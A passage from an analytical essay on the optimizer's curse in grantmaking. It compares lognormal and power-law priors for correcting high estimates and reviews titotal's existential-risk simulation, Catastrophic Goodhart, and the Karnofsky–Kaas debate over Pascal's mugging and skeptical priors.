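The prior in the earlier examples is lognormal, with a median of 1 times the funding bar and a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. An alternative is a power law, in which the density of grants with a true value of x is proportional to x^(−a). If a is 2 and no grant is worth less than 0.5 times the bar, the share of grants worth more than x is 0.5 ÷ x, so each tenfold increase in x divides the share by ten. Under the lognormal prior, each tenfold increase in x divides the share by a larger factor than the one before.

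| True value above | Share of grants, lognormal prior | Share of grants, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3.2 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 5% |
| 100 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2,000 |

A funder's records would rarely show which prior is right about the top. Even if the power law held, and the funder somehow knew the exact true values of 100 past grants, there would be a 61% chance that none of them was worth more than 100. (The priors also differ at the bottom, where the lognormal one puts 27% of grants below 0.5, but this has little effect on how to correct a high estimate.)

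A distribution is heavy-tailed if rare cases are so large that they dominate the total. With a = 2, grants worth 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and so on contribute equally to the total. The average is therefore infinite unless true values have a maximum. The value of AI safety grants does have a maximum, because no grant can remove more than all of the risk.

### The correction under a power law

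Suppose the funder's estimate V is the true value x multiplied by a random error e, so an error of 3 means that the estimate is three times too high. If f is the density of the errors, the density of getting the estimate V for a grant worth x is f(V/x) ÷ x. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior density:

posterior density of x ∝ x^(−a) × f(V/x) ÷ x

To get the posterior mean, we multiply this density by x, add it up over all x, and divide by the sum of the density itself:

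posterior mean = ∫ x^(−a) f(V/x) dx ÷ ∫ x^(−a−1) f(V/x) dx

Now replace x with V/e in both integrals. The top becomes V^(1−a) × E[e^(a−2)] and the bottom becomes V^(−a) × E[e^(a−1)], where E[ ] is the average over all the errors the funder might make before any selection. Dividing one by the other leaves:

posterior mean = V × E[e^(a−2)] ÷ E[e^(a−1)]

The factor multiplying V doesn't depend on V, so an estimate of 1,000 keeps the same fraction of its value as an estimate of 100, as long as both are well above the cutoff, the lowest true value a grant can have. This is the flat discount Karnofsky objected to, and it is correct under this prior.

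With a = 2, the average in the numerator is 1 and the formula reduces to V ÷ E[e]. If the errors average 1, the funder should take every high estimate at face value. If the errors are lognormal and an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, their average is above 1. The funder should then multiply a high estimate by 0.52 if the noise is 0.5 orders of magnitude, or by 0.07 if it is 1.0.

The correction factor depends strongly on the exponent a. With the same lognormal errors, the factor is exactly 1 at a = 1.5 for any amount of noise. At a = 3, where excellent grants are much rarer, it is 0.14 for noise of 0.5 and about 0.0004 for noise of 1.0.

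The next table compares posterior means under the two priors from the start of this section, with noise of 0.5. Values are in multiples of the bar.

| Estimate | Lognormal prior | Power law, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 14 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 515 |

The choice between these priors hardly matters for ordinary estimates, but at an estimate of 1,000 the corrected values differ by a factor of 12. The invented $500,000 grant, with its estimate of 4 and noise of 1.1, is an ordinary case. Its corrected value is 3.0 under the power law and 2.2 under the lognormal prior. The constant factor doesn't apply to it, because an estimate so close to the cutoff can't shrink much further.

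The shape of the prior also affects how heavily the correction penalizes noise. Suppose one grant has an estimate of 100 and noise of 0.5, and a rival has noise of 1.0. To tie after correction, the rival needs an estimate of about 570 under the power law and about 37,000 under the lognormal prior. A funder that believes in rare, enormous successes should therefore be more willing to back a speculative grant with a very high estimate.

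### Evidence from a search engine

Companies that run online experiments can measure the shape of their prior. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, analyzed about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, each testing a change on some of its users. They fitted a t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, to the true effects of the changes. The fit implies an exponent a between 2 and 3.

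An overview of the same work shows what this does to the correction. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, used an exponent of about 2.3 and a typical standard error of 0.0224 percentage points of improvement. They compared this prior with a normal one that roughly matches the mean and variance of the Bing data. The normal prior keeps about 40% of every estimate. The heavy-tailed prior cuts small estimates harder and large ones much less:

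| Measured improvement (percentage points) | Corrected, heavy-tailed prior | Corrected, normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.054 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.081 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Most changes to Bing do almost nothing, so a modest measured gain is probably luck. A gain nearly seven standard errors above zero is almost certainly real, and under the heavy-tailed prior, real effects of that size are rare but plausible. A normal prior shrinks the modest gain too little and the large one too much.

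The shape also changes how a company should use its testing capacity. In the published version of their work, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), Azevedo and his coauthors show that when the tails are fat enough (a power-law exponent of 4 or less), a company does better with many small tests than with a few large ones. This is because a rough test is enough to spot the huge successes that provide most of the gains. A funder might conclude that it should look briefly at many proposals instead of studying a few in depth.

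That conclusion depends on how the noise behaves. Bing's noise adds to the true effect, and its size depends on the number of users rather than the size of the effect, so luck is not a plausible explanation for a result of seven standard errors. In a grant model, errors multiply, so an estimate of 1,000 is as likely to be ten times too high as an estimate of 10. A very high estimate is therefore not strong evidence against luck in the way a very high Bing result is. The Bing results support heavy tails in the value of product changes but leave open whether the value of grants has them. Even if it does, a funder can justify the same light correction only if its estimates have Bing's kind of error.

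### A model of ranked threats

The largest published claim about the optimizer's curse in this area concerns threats, not grants. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) simulates a researcher who estimates the probability that each of 100 threats will destroy humanity and then ranks the threats. A threat's probability is a factor in a grant's estimated value, so an error in the probability carries straight through to V.

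In the simulation, the threats' true probabilities follow a power law with a = 2 and a cutoff of one in ten million. Each estimate is the true probability times a lognormal error with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, so about a third of the estimates are wrong by more than a factor of 100. The simulation caps estimates at 100%. In one run, the top-ranked threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the top estimate was typically around 1%, the true probability of that threat was around one in a million, and the median overstatement was a factor of 60,000.

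The model assumes a power law by analogy with earthquakes, floods, wildfires, war deaths and terrorist attacks, which roughly follow power laws over some range, usually with exponents between 2 and 3. titotal admits that this is a weak argument, because those power laws describe small and large events of one kind, whereas the model compares different kinds of threat. The noise figure comes from surveys in which experts' estimates of the same risk differ by many orders of magnitude. This spread measures disagreement, and the actual errors could be larger or smaller.

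titotal then varied one assumption at a time:

- With 10 threats instead of 100, the median overstatement is about 1,000-fold. With 1,000 threats it is about a million-fold. Looking at more threats barely raises the true probability of the one that comes first.
- Each extra order of magnitude of noise multiplies the overstatement by about 100. Reducing the noise from 3 orders to 2 hardly improves the choice of threat, but reducing it to 1 makes the chosen threat about ten times as dangerous in reality.
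- Raising the exponent from 2 to 4 makes little difference, and lowering it to 1.5 reduces the overstatement noticeably.
- If the researcher underestimates every threat by an average factor of 1,000, the top one still looks at least ten times too dangerous.

The overstatement can shrink or reverse when several assumptions change together, for example with a very heavy-tailed prior, only 10 threats, noise of one order of magnitude and a strong bias toward optimism. Changing a single assumption can do the same if the change is much larger, such as when the researcher underestimates the average threat by a factor of a million or more. Pushing the assumptions the other way produces a trillion-fold overstatement.

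These results are close to those for the simplest case. With a = 2, the true probabilities have a standard deviation of only 0.43 orders of magnitude, and the noise is almost five times as large, so ranking these threats is nearly the same as ranking equally dangerous ones. For 100 equal options, the overstatement averages 2.51 standard deviations of the noise, which here is 5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000.

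### Median and mean in the threat model

The figure of 60,000 is a median, but a funder that wants to do the most good in expectation needs the mean. We can calculate both by applying Bayes' rule to the model's assumptions. The calculation below, which is not in titotal's post, uses an estimate of 1%, keeps the cutoff of one in ten million, and caps true probabilities at 100%.

With a = 2 and noise of 2 orders of magnitude, the posterior median is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ and the posterior mean is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate is therefore about 29,000 times the median and 850 times the mean. The true probability has about a 1 in 870 chance of being above 0.1%, and that chance accounts for 64% of the mean.

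| Exponent a | Noise (orders of magnitude) | Estimate ÷ posterior median | Estimate ÷ posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 29,000 | 850 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 11,000 | 190 |
| 2 | 1 | 200 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3,100 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 310 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 14 | 1.2 |

The median overstatement is large in every row. The mean overstatement ranges from enormous to negligible, and at a = 1.5 it is small even when the noise is a factor of 100. A headline about medians can therefore be right but of little help in deciding how much money a threat deserves.

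The correction also doesn't depend on ranking the threats. titotal accepts that someone who picked one threat at random and estimated only that one would escape the optimizer's curse. But if the model's prior is right, that person should still correct an estimate of 1% by the same amount, because the prior makes a true probability of 1% extremely unlikely. Ranking many threats makes such an estimate more likely to occur.

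### Speculative and well-studied threats

Another simulation, like the earlier one of charities, has 50 grounded threats with noise of 1 order of magnitude and 50 speculative threats with noise of 2 orders. In the median run, the top speculative threat looks 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one is actually 4 times as dangerous as the speculative one. titotal points out that in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risks, Toby Ord put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. If Ord thought his AI estimate was much less certain than his nuclear war estimate, he could consistently conclude that nuclear war was the bigger threat.

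We can check this with Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. With a = 2 and noise of 2 orders of magnitude for AI and 1 for nuclear war, the posterior mean is 0.003% for AI and 0.007% for nuclear war, so the ranking reverses. If the noise for AI is 1.5 orders of magnitude instead, its posterior mean is 3.7 times that of nuclear war. The reversal therefore depends on whether the typical error in the AI estimate is a factor of 100 or a factor of 30, and nobody can tell which it is.

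### What the critics dispute

Much of the criticism under the post concerns how widely the model spreads true threats and errors. The commenter dan.pandori noted that the true threats all lie within about two orders of magnitude, while the errors span eight. He thought the first range was much too narrow and the second probably too wide, and that these choices fully explained the result. He also argued that a combination of many people's estimates should be less noisy than any one person's, though he conceded that his case for smaller errors was weak.

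titotal replied with a new run, using a = 1.5 and noise of 1.5 orders. The most dangerous threat in it was really seven orders of magnitude worse than the least dangerous one, yet the top-ranked threat was still overestimated by a factor of about 10,000. Over many runs the median overstatement was more than 100-fold. titotal added that survey answers to some questions span 11 orders of magnitude, which is probably more than the real threats do.

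The reply answers the complaint about the median. The table above suggests that dan.pandori was largely right about the mean, since an estimate of 1% is only 2.7 times too high with these settings. With a = 2, the chance that at least one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more is 1 in 1,000, compared with 27% when a = 1.5. A researcher who starts with a = 2 has therefore almost ruled out such a threat before making any estimates.

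For the same reason, departures from the power law may not make the curse worse, although titotal assumes they probably would. They do if the distribution is equally narrow in the middle and has a thinner tail, but a wide lognormal prior behaves differently. Suppose the median threat has a true probability of one in a million and the standard deviation across threats is 2 orders of magnitude, so that about 2 threats in 100 are truly above 1%. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, an estimate of 1% has a posterior mean of 0.7%. In the post, titotal identifies the power law as the assumption most likely to be wrong.

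Jack_S, the commenter who objected that nobody in the model learns from evidence, also disputed its account of where the estimates come from. He argued that several people identified AI as a threat independently, often well before anyone put numbers on it, and that researchers from unrelated backgrounds, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, reached similar conclusions by weighing arguments. If so, their estimates are partly independent, and combining them reduces the noise. Averaging four fully independent estimates, each with noise of 2 orders of magnitude, would reduce the noise to 1 order. With a = 2, this would cut the mean overstatement of a 1% estimate from 850-fold to 14-fold.

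titotal anticipates this objection and attributes the agreement to shared influence. In the post's account, early concern about AI spread from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom into the effective altruism movement, where Ord and others wrote the rankings that later researchers relied on. People who found the danger implausible may also have left, and those who found it convincing had more reason to recruit. The post's best evidence that discussion doesn't remove errors is a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that paid participants to persuade one another. Few of them changed their minds.

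We can't check either history against outcomes. People in the tournament kept disagreeing, which is a reason to think that noise remains large, but this doesn't show that those who rate the AI risk highly share an error. Shared influence could equally have spread a correct belief. Jack_S has a stronger argument that the claim about AI in particular needs more evidence than a general model of 100 anonymous threats can supply. Evidence about one threat, such as tests of what AI systems can do, should move the estimate for that threat away from the common prior, and the model has no way to include it.

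The commenter Daniel Friedrich adds up several scenarios, including accidents, wars and dictatorships, to get his probability of an AI catastrophe, and he could not see which of them the prior should reduce. Cutting the total by orders of magnitude would require him to be very confident that AI progress will stall or that every one of those scenarios is remote, which he did not consider modest.

The commenter simon pointed out that a funder choosing a cause needs to know how much an extra dollar or hour changes the outcome, not just how likely the threat is, so one model has to include uncertainty about both the threat and the project. He thought people can more easily form a prior about how often projects succeed than about how often humanity ends. A separate dispute is whether anyone can defend a single prior that covers both a health program and a project to prevent extinction.

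### When the noise has the heavy tail

The examples so far have assumed lognormal errors, which follow a bell curve on the log scale. Real models also contain occasional blunders, such as a misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit, that cause errors far larger than usual. The errors can then have a heavier tail than the true values, and a very high estimate may carry almost no information about a grant's true value.

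Thomas and Kwa (2023) explain why in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose an estimate is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If both parts follow bell curves, extreme values of either are very rare, and fewer than 1% of results at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5. A very high estimate therefore most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly large error, so the true value tends to rise with the estimate. If both parts have heavy tails, a very high estimate almost always comes from one extreme part and one ordinary part. When the error has the heavier tail, the extreme part is nearly always the error.

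*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both halves of this. If the error's tail is heavy enough and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, then as the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the options that pass falls back to the average of all options. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential curve and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the options that pass grows without limit. The paper concerns training AI systems to score well on a learned measure of human approval. It tests the shape of the scores directly on tens of thousands of generated outputs and finds them mostly consistent with light tails, but no funder can run such a test on its grant estimates.

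Because errors in grant estimates multiply, the theorems apply to the logarithms of the estimates. In an invented example, 95% of a funder's estimates have noise of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and the other 5% contain a blunder that raises the noise to 2 orders. The funder can't tell which estimates contain blunders. The corrected values below use the two priors from the start of this section.

| Estimate | Lognormal prior, no blunders | Lognormal prior, 5% blunders | Power law, no blunders | Power law, 5% blunders |
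|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 14 | 9.5 | 52 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 3.6 | 515 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 139 | 3.2 | 5,154 | 620 |

With the lognormal prior, a grant estimated at 100 is a better choice than one estimated at 10,000, because an estimate much above 100 is more likely to come from a blunder than from an excellent grant. With the power law, excellent grants are common enough that a higher estimate still indicates a better grant. A grant estimated at 10,000 could be worth anything from 3 to about 5,000 times the bar, depending on how common extreme grant values and extreme errors are, which the funder has almost no data about.

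The theorems assume that the error is independent of the true value. Commenters on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* doubted that this is realistic. One gave the example of an expert who usually judges proposals well, but whose judgment no longer tracks merit when a proposal is written with extraordinary manipulative skill. Grant applications pose a milder version of this problem, since persuasive writing may raise estimates most for the weakest projects.

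Kwa and colleagues give an example in which choosing options with high estimates works poorly because the error depends on the true value, even though neither has heavy tails. True values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Estimates have normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary options, those with true values between −1 and 1, and are exact for all others. About 97% of the options with an estimate above 3 are ordinary ones with a lucky error. The average true value above that threshold is about 0.34, compared with 0.74 for a threshold of 1. If every estimate were equally noisy, the average would grow without limit as the threshold rose. Here it never exceeds 1, because nearly all the options that pass a very high threshold have true values of 1 or less. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but its assumptions imply 1.) A funder could face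 this problem if it knows its outstanding grantees well and has only a vague idea of everyone else.

A funder can at least look for blunders, and in the example this matters more when the estimate is high. If it rechecks the model behind an estimate of 10 and finds no blunder, the corrected value hardly changes. If it does the same for an estimate of 1,000, the corrected value rises from 3.6 to 44 under the lognormal prior, and from 200 to 515 under the power law.

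## Does a skeptical prior rule out long shots, and can one be defended?

In some of the examples above, a very high estimate lost most of its value because it probably contained a blunder. On the GiveWell blog in 2011, Holden Karnofsky claimed more broadly that the higher a very rough estimate of a grant's value, the less a donor should expect from the grant. He was arguing against donors who multiply out their best guesses and act on the result without adjusting it. He imagined someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Someone who took the guess literally would let the child drown. If donors relied on unadjusted estimates, charities would also gain by disclosing little, because details might reveal that they achieve less than they could in theory.

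Karnofsky's most extreme case is Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people unless he gets the money. However unlikely his story is, he can name a number so large that the expected harm exceeds the cost of paying. Karnofsky had met many people who reasoned similarly about human extinction and who held that any imaginable chance of preventing it would justify a donation.

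### Why larger claims can count for less

The claim rests on the formula given earlier for a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate X whose noise is also X:

corrected value = X ÷ (X² + 1)

Karnofsky set the noise that high because the true value behind a very rough estimate of X could easily be 0 or 2X. The corrected value is highest, at 0.5, for an estimate of 1, and is only 0.001 for an estimate of 1,000. A mugger who threatens 100 people therefore deserves less attention than one who threatens a single person. This matched Karnofsky's intuition, which he said he trusted more than the formula.

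More evidence raises the peak. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a follow-up from November 2011, Karnofsky supposed that K independent estimates, all equally rough, agree on X. The noise falls to X ÷ √K, and the corrected value becomes KX ÷ (X² + K), whose maximum is √K ÷ 2. An estimate of 10 keeps half its value if 100 such estimates support it, and 90% if 900 do. Karnofsky concluded that a donor with poor information should put effort into checking a charity's story from new angles rather than refining the figure.

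The reversal depends on the assumptions that the noise grows with the claim and that the prior has thin tails, meaning it gives extreme values almost no probability.

If the noise stayed at 1 for every estimate, the corrected value would always be half of the estimate X. Toby Ord doubted that noise grows as fast as Karnofsky assumed, and suggested X ÷ 2 or the square root of X. With noise of X ÷ 2, the corrected value still peaks and then falls, but the peak is now 1, at an estimate of 2. With the square root, the corrected value is X ÷ (1 + X), which keeps rising but stays below 1. Larger estimates therefore end up with lower corrected values only if noise grows faster than the square root of the estimate.

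Karnofsky defended his assumption by arguing that, for back-of-the-envelope figures, the chance that the right answer is average should be the same whatever the estimate X. This requires noise proportional to X. He would have suspected a mistake, for example, if his own calculation for mosquito nets had come out at $0.0001 per life saved. The argument is persuasive when the noise comes from blunders, but less so for a grant model, whose noise depends mainly on how many of its inputs are guesses.

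The difference is large when values vary by multiples. Karnofsky held that his analysis carries over to a lognormal prior if one works with logarithms. The usual prior has a median of 1 times the funding bar and a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. If the noise grows with the claim, so that estimates of 10, 100 and 1,000 times the bar have noise of 1, 2 and 3 orders, their posterior means fall from 2.7 to 2.4 to 2.3. If the noise is 1 order for all three, the means rise from 2.7 to 4.3 to 6.8.

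### Ord's objection to the prior

Ord accepted that estimates need adjusting, and said that Giving What We Can already adjusted them informally, but he objected to the shape of the prior. He wrote that the right distribution in cases like Pascal's mugging is neither normal nor lognormal. He later cited smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution (the spread of high-yielding crops in poor countries) as successes too large to fit either distribution. His own rough prior mixed normal, lognormal and even more skewed distributions.

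Karnofsky replied that a lognormal prior was more reasonable in such cases than Ord thought, and that most of his argument didn't depend on it. He thought the important question was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. If it does, he expected his conclusions to hold, though he had not proved this.

We can test it by keeping his assumption about noise and changing the prior. The table compares his normal prior with two t-distributions, the kind of curve fitted to the Bing experiments. These have power-law tails with exponent a. If a is above 2, the chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises.

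| Estimate (noise equal to the estimate) | Normal prior | Power-law tails, a = 2.5 | Power-law tails, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 14 |

Karnofsky's guess holds in this model. Larger claims count for less when a is 2.5 and for more when it is 1.5. But when a is 2.5, the decline is much slower than under the normal prior, and an estimate of 1,000 keeps about 80 times as much value. Whether a long shot is still worth funding depends on how much value it keeps, as well as on whether larger claims count for more or less.

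### Kaas's reply

Steven Kaas, who posts as steven0461, built his long response, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), around this point about amounts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk charity that stood to gain from the conclusion, funded the post, and Karnofsky gave feedback on it.

Kaas begins with a case that favors Karnofsky. A charity wants to invent "metawidgets", which have a 4,999 in 10,000 chance of being worth nothing, a 5,000 in 10,000 chance of being worth 1, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100. An analyst finds the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If the analyst reports 100, that value becomes four times as likely relative to the others, but the expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54 because the evidence is too weak for so rare an outcome. If the analyst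 were right 99% of the time, the same report would raise the expected value to 3.4. Kaas concludes that the strength of the evidence matters, whether it comes from many independent checks or from one very good one.

He then warns that shrinking an estimate counts the prior twice if the analyst has already been skeptical, as with GiveWell's published figures. Kaas is right not to rest his conclusion on this, because it affects how much to shrink an estimate but gives no reason to trust a raw one.

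His main argument is that Karnofsky's models rule out long shots only because their priors make large values practically impossible from the start. Under the normal prior, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less probable than the mean. The evidence is also always weak. When the standard deviation of the noise equals the estimate X, the estimate favors a true value of X over a true value of 0 by a factor of only 1.65, however large X is.

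Kaas asks how extreme a prior would have to be to rule out real projects. He treats each project as a bet that either achieves its estimated value or achieves nothing. His better understood example is asteroid tracking. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so preventing one century's risk saves about 10,000 of the people now alive, on average. Surveys that ruled out an imminent impact cost about $100 million, or $10,000 per life, compared with about $1,000 for international aid. Asteroid tracking therefore beats aid only if one also values future generations. For AI research, he uses Anna Salamon's estimate, given in a talk, that each dollar saves eight lives. He rounds this to 10,000 times the value of aid, so a donor who cares only about people now alive would prefer aid only if they thought the estimate had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance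 of being right.

Salamon's figure is very rough, as Kaas acknowledges. His all-or-nothing bet also leaves out the most likely kind of error, in which the true value lies between zero and the estimate. A lognormal prior allows for this. Suppose the median project of this kind is worth a hundredth as much as aid, and the estimate of 10,000 times the value of aid has noise with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude. If true values have a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, the posterior mean is 1.3 times the value of aid. If the standard deviation is 1.5 orders, the posterior mean is 66 times the value of aid, although the posterior median is only 1.4 times.

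Before anyone looked at a project, its chance of being as good as Salamon estimated was 1 in a billion under the narrower prior and about 1 in 30,000 under the wider one. This supports Kaas's claim that only extreme priors outweigh estimates of this size. It also shows that changing a quantity nobody has measured by half an order of magnitude can change a donor's conclusion by a factor of 50.

### Does anything justify an extreme prior?

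Karnofsky based his prior on experience. He wrote that even the few actions whose results a person has seen are some evidence of how much good an action usually does. He also believed that quick calculations had predicted enormous value for many past projects and that few had delivered it. Kaas replied that personal experience is a poor guide to efforts on a global scale, because people notice only the small, direct effects of what they do. A few failed long shots are also weak evidence, since ten in a row would fail about 35% of the time even if each had a 10% chance of success.

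A better justification for a skeptical prior is that someone would already have taken such bargains. Kaas accepts that he therefore needs to explain why AI risk had been neglected. He suggests it was because the subject crosses many academic fields, sounds absurd, and had no expert consensus. He admits that these facts are also some evidence that the problem isn't real.

The historical record is a stronger reason to reject the normal prior. Carl Shulman, commenting on the November post, noted that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones. Under a normal prior, only about one charity in hundreds of billions would be more than seven standard deviations above the median. No study could convince a donor with this prior that a charity was that good, because a hoax or a systematic error would always be a more likely explanation.

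Shulman also derived a "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and prosperous future, some projects that prevent extinction, such as asteroid tracking, must be immensely valuable. A normal or lognormal prior makes projects that valuable nearly impossible. A donor who held either prior would have to conclude, without looking at any evidence about the future, that humanity is almost certainly doomed or will have a limited future. This is a good objection to a fixed prior over lives saved, though its strength depends on counting future people and on how wide the lognormal prior is.

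Kaas adds a thought experiment to test whether anyone really holds such beliefs. A magic coin always lands heads if extinction is preventable and the future is vast, and is otherwise fair. Someone who gave the first possibility a prior probability of 10⁻²² would need to see 73 heads in a row to reach even odds, and someone who gave it one in a billion would need 30. Kaas thinks most people would change their minds after a few dozen heads.

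Not every steep prior is that extreme. Kaas considers a power law in which one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and one in a million saves at least 100,000. One in a million is less prohibitive than it sounds, because most of those charities are obviously poor choices that donors can rule out just by knowing what they do. Donors also don't need to be sure, since a 1% chance of saving 100,000 lives has the same expected value as a certainty of saving 1,000. But raising the probability from one in a million to 1% takes evidence that favors the claim by a factor of about 10,000. No study of extinction risk can provide evidence like that from randomized trials of mosquito nets, so Kaas's comparison makes the task look easier than it is.

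Karnofsky's other reason for a steep prior was that a shallower one obliges people to pay Pascal's mugger. Kaas answers that a probability should come from a model of the world, not from a wish for sensible decisions. He finds a possible basis for a steep prior in a comment by the economist Robin Hanson, who observed that most people can't determine the fate of vast numbers of others. Suppose the average person decisively affects one life. Then at most one person in N can decisively affect N lives, since otherwise the average would exceed one. The prior for a claim to affect N lives is therefore no higher than about 1/N. If the evidence favors the claim by a factor of L, and N is much larger than L, the expected value is at most about L lives, because N cancels out.

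On this view, a large claimed payoff isn't enough to make a long shot worth pursuing, and the evidence for it must also be strong. Kaas thinks the view would force someone who appears to live just before humanity's expansion into space to take odd hypotheses seriously, such as living in a simulation. He also doubts that anyone should be certain of this reasoning, and if there is even a modest chance that it is wrong, the mugger's large numbers matter again.

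### What Karnofsky conceded

Karnofsky agreed with the title of Kaas's post, and said he always had. In his view, the possibility of an enormous benefit neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one. He still rejected charities that have no strong argument that they can make a difference and rely on the size of the stakes for their appeal. Kaas agreed that donors shouldn't just back whichever charity claims the largest number. They still disagreed about how strong a charity's case must be, and probably about whether MIRI had made a strong enough one.

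Karnofsky gave two answers to the charge that his prior was extreme. One was that his prior concerns how good an action is relative to other actions, rather than how many lives it saves. Suppose action A has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and action B has a 50% chance of saving one. A's expected value looks astronomically higher than B's, but B might also have long-term effects that give it a tiny chance of changing humanity's future. Both expected values would then be enormous, and the ratio between them much smaller. This avoids Shulman's doomsday argument, because a vast future raises the value of ordinary actions too.

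Kaas had considered one such effect. He supposed that a country of 100 million people could bring space colonization forward by one month, and calculated that saving one life there would be worth as much as reducing the risk of extinction by less than one in a billion billion. A million-dollar project would then need only about a one in a million billion chance of preventing extinction to do as much good per dollar as saving lives there. The one-month figure is invented, and economic growth might make the future safer or more dangerous in ways that matter more than speed. Still, it would be a surprising coincidence if the cheapest way of saving lives today were also the best way of preventing extinction. Karnofsky's answer can shrink the advantage of a long shot but doesn't show that it disappears.

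His other answer was that someone can assign a claim a very low probability and still be open to evidence for it. If someone promises to pick a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, every number starts with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, yet hearing the result makes one of them more than 50% likely. The example shows that a tiny prior probability is not always a mistake, but it works because the announcement is very strong evidence. In Karnofsky's model, an estimate never favors a large claim over zero by more than a factor of 1.65, so it could barely raise such a low prior.

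### Can anyone write the prior down?

Karnofsky believed that donors can rarely make the adjustment with an explicit calculation, partly because the choice of reference class is debatable. He thought that his mind drew on many reference classes at once, and that relying only on what he could name and justify would make him less accurate. He admitted that people can use going with their gut as an excuse to believe what they want.

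For example, he preferred mosquito nets to deworming partly because deaths are easier to count than illness, and because several randomized trials of nets had agreed. For deworming, he knew of only one randomized trial that allowed for effects on untreated people, and it covered 75 schools in one part of Kenya. These facts affect how noisy the estimates are, but he could not turn them into a standard deviation. Dario Amodei, who had written up the formula for him, agreed. He compared calculating the expected value of such choices to explaining World War II by simulating elementary particles, which is valid in principle but hopeless in practice.

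Other commenters trusted formulas more. Jonah S. argued that charities may differ by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition is often insensitive to differences of that size. Tobi Fankhänel cited a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that crude formulas often predict better than experts. Karnofsky accepted that this is sometimes true, but replied that expected-value calculations are usually more complicated and take guesses as inputs. Dawes's result also can't settle the matter for speculative grants, because comparing a formula with an expert requires outcomes to score both against.

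Christian Smith, who had been the point person on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, made the fullest case against formal priors in his 2019 essay *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, published on Coverage Critic. He takes "wrong-way reduction" from David Chapman, who uses it for a simple solution that turns out to be harder than the original problem. Such solutions have the form "if we had a thing we don't usually have, we could solve this", and here the missing thing is the prior. Christian Smith accepts that Smith and Winkler's correction may work very well for an organization with many past estimates and precise measurements of the results, but most philanthropic funders have neither.

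He argues that a made-up prior only hides the gap. Asked for the chance that someone will emulate a human brain on a computer in his lifetime, he thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. He calls such figures hazy probabilities. A model treats them like the odds of a coin toss, although another careful person could give an answer 100 times higher or lower.

People often respond to ignorance by treating all possibilities as equally likely. Brian Slesinsky proposed a similar approach to Karnofsky, giving each of N charities a 1/N chance of being the best. Karnofsky rejected it because it ignores what donors already know. Christian Smith objects that ignorance is not a probability distribution, and a simple example supports his objection. Suppose a funder knows only that a grant is worth between 0.01 and 100 times the bar. If every value in that range is equally likely,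 the grant has a 99% chance of beating the bar. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the chance is 50%.

Christian Smith also criticizes Karnofsky for claiming to have a prior but declining to calculate with it. Smith argues that anyone who can draw a prior can do the calculation, so he suspects that Karnofsky's intuition isn't a prior and that "Bayesian adjustment" is a grand name for ordinary critical thinking. His criticism of the name is fair, but Karnofsky's argument requires only knowing that a claim is implausible, and a person can know that without being able to say how implausible it is.

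### Replies to Christian Smith

Defenders of the Bayesian approach replied that Smith and Winkler had already solved the optimizer's curse with their second proposition, about choosing by posterior mean. Critics pointed out that the proof works for any prior, however foolish, because it averages over the funder's own beliefs.

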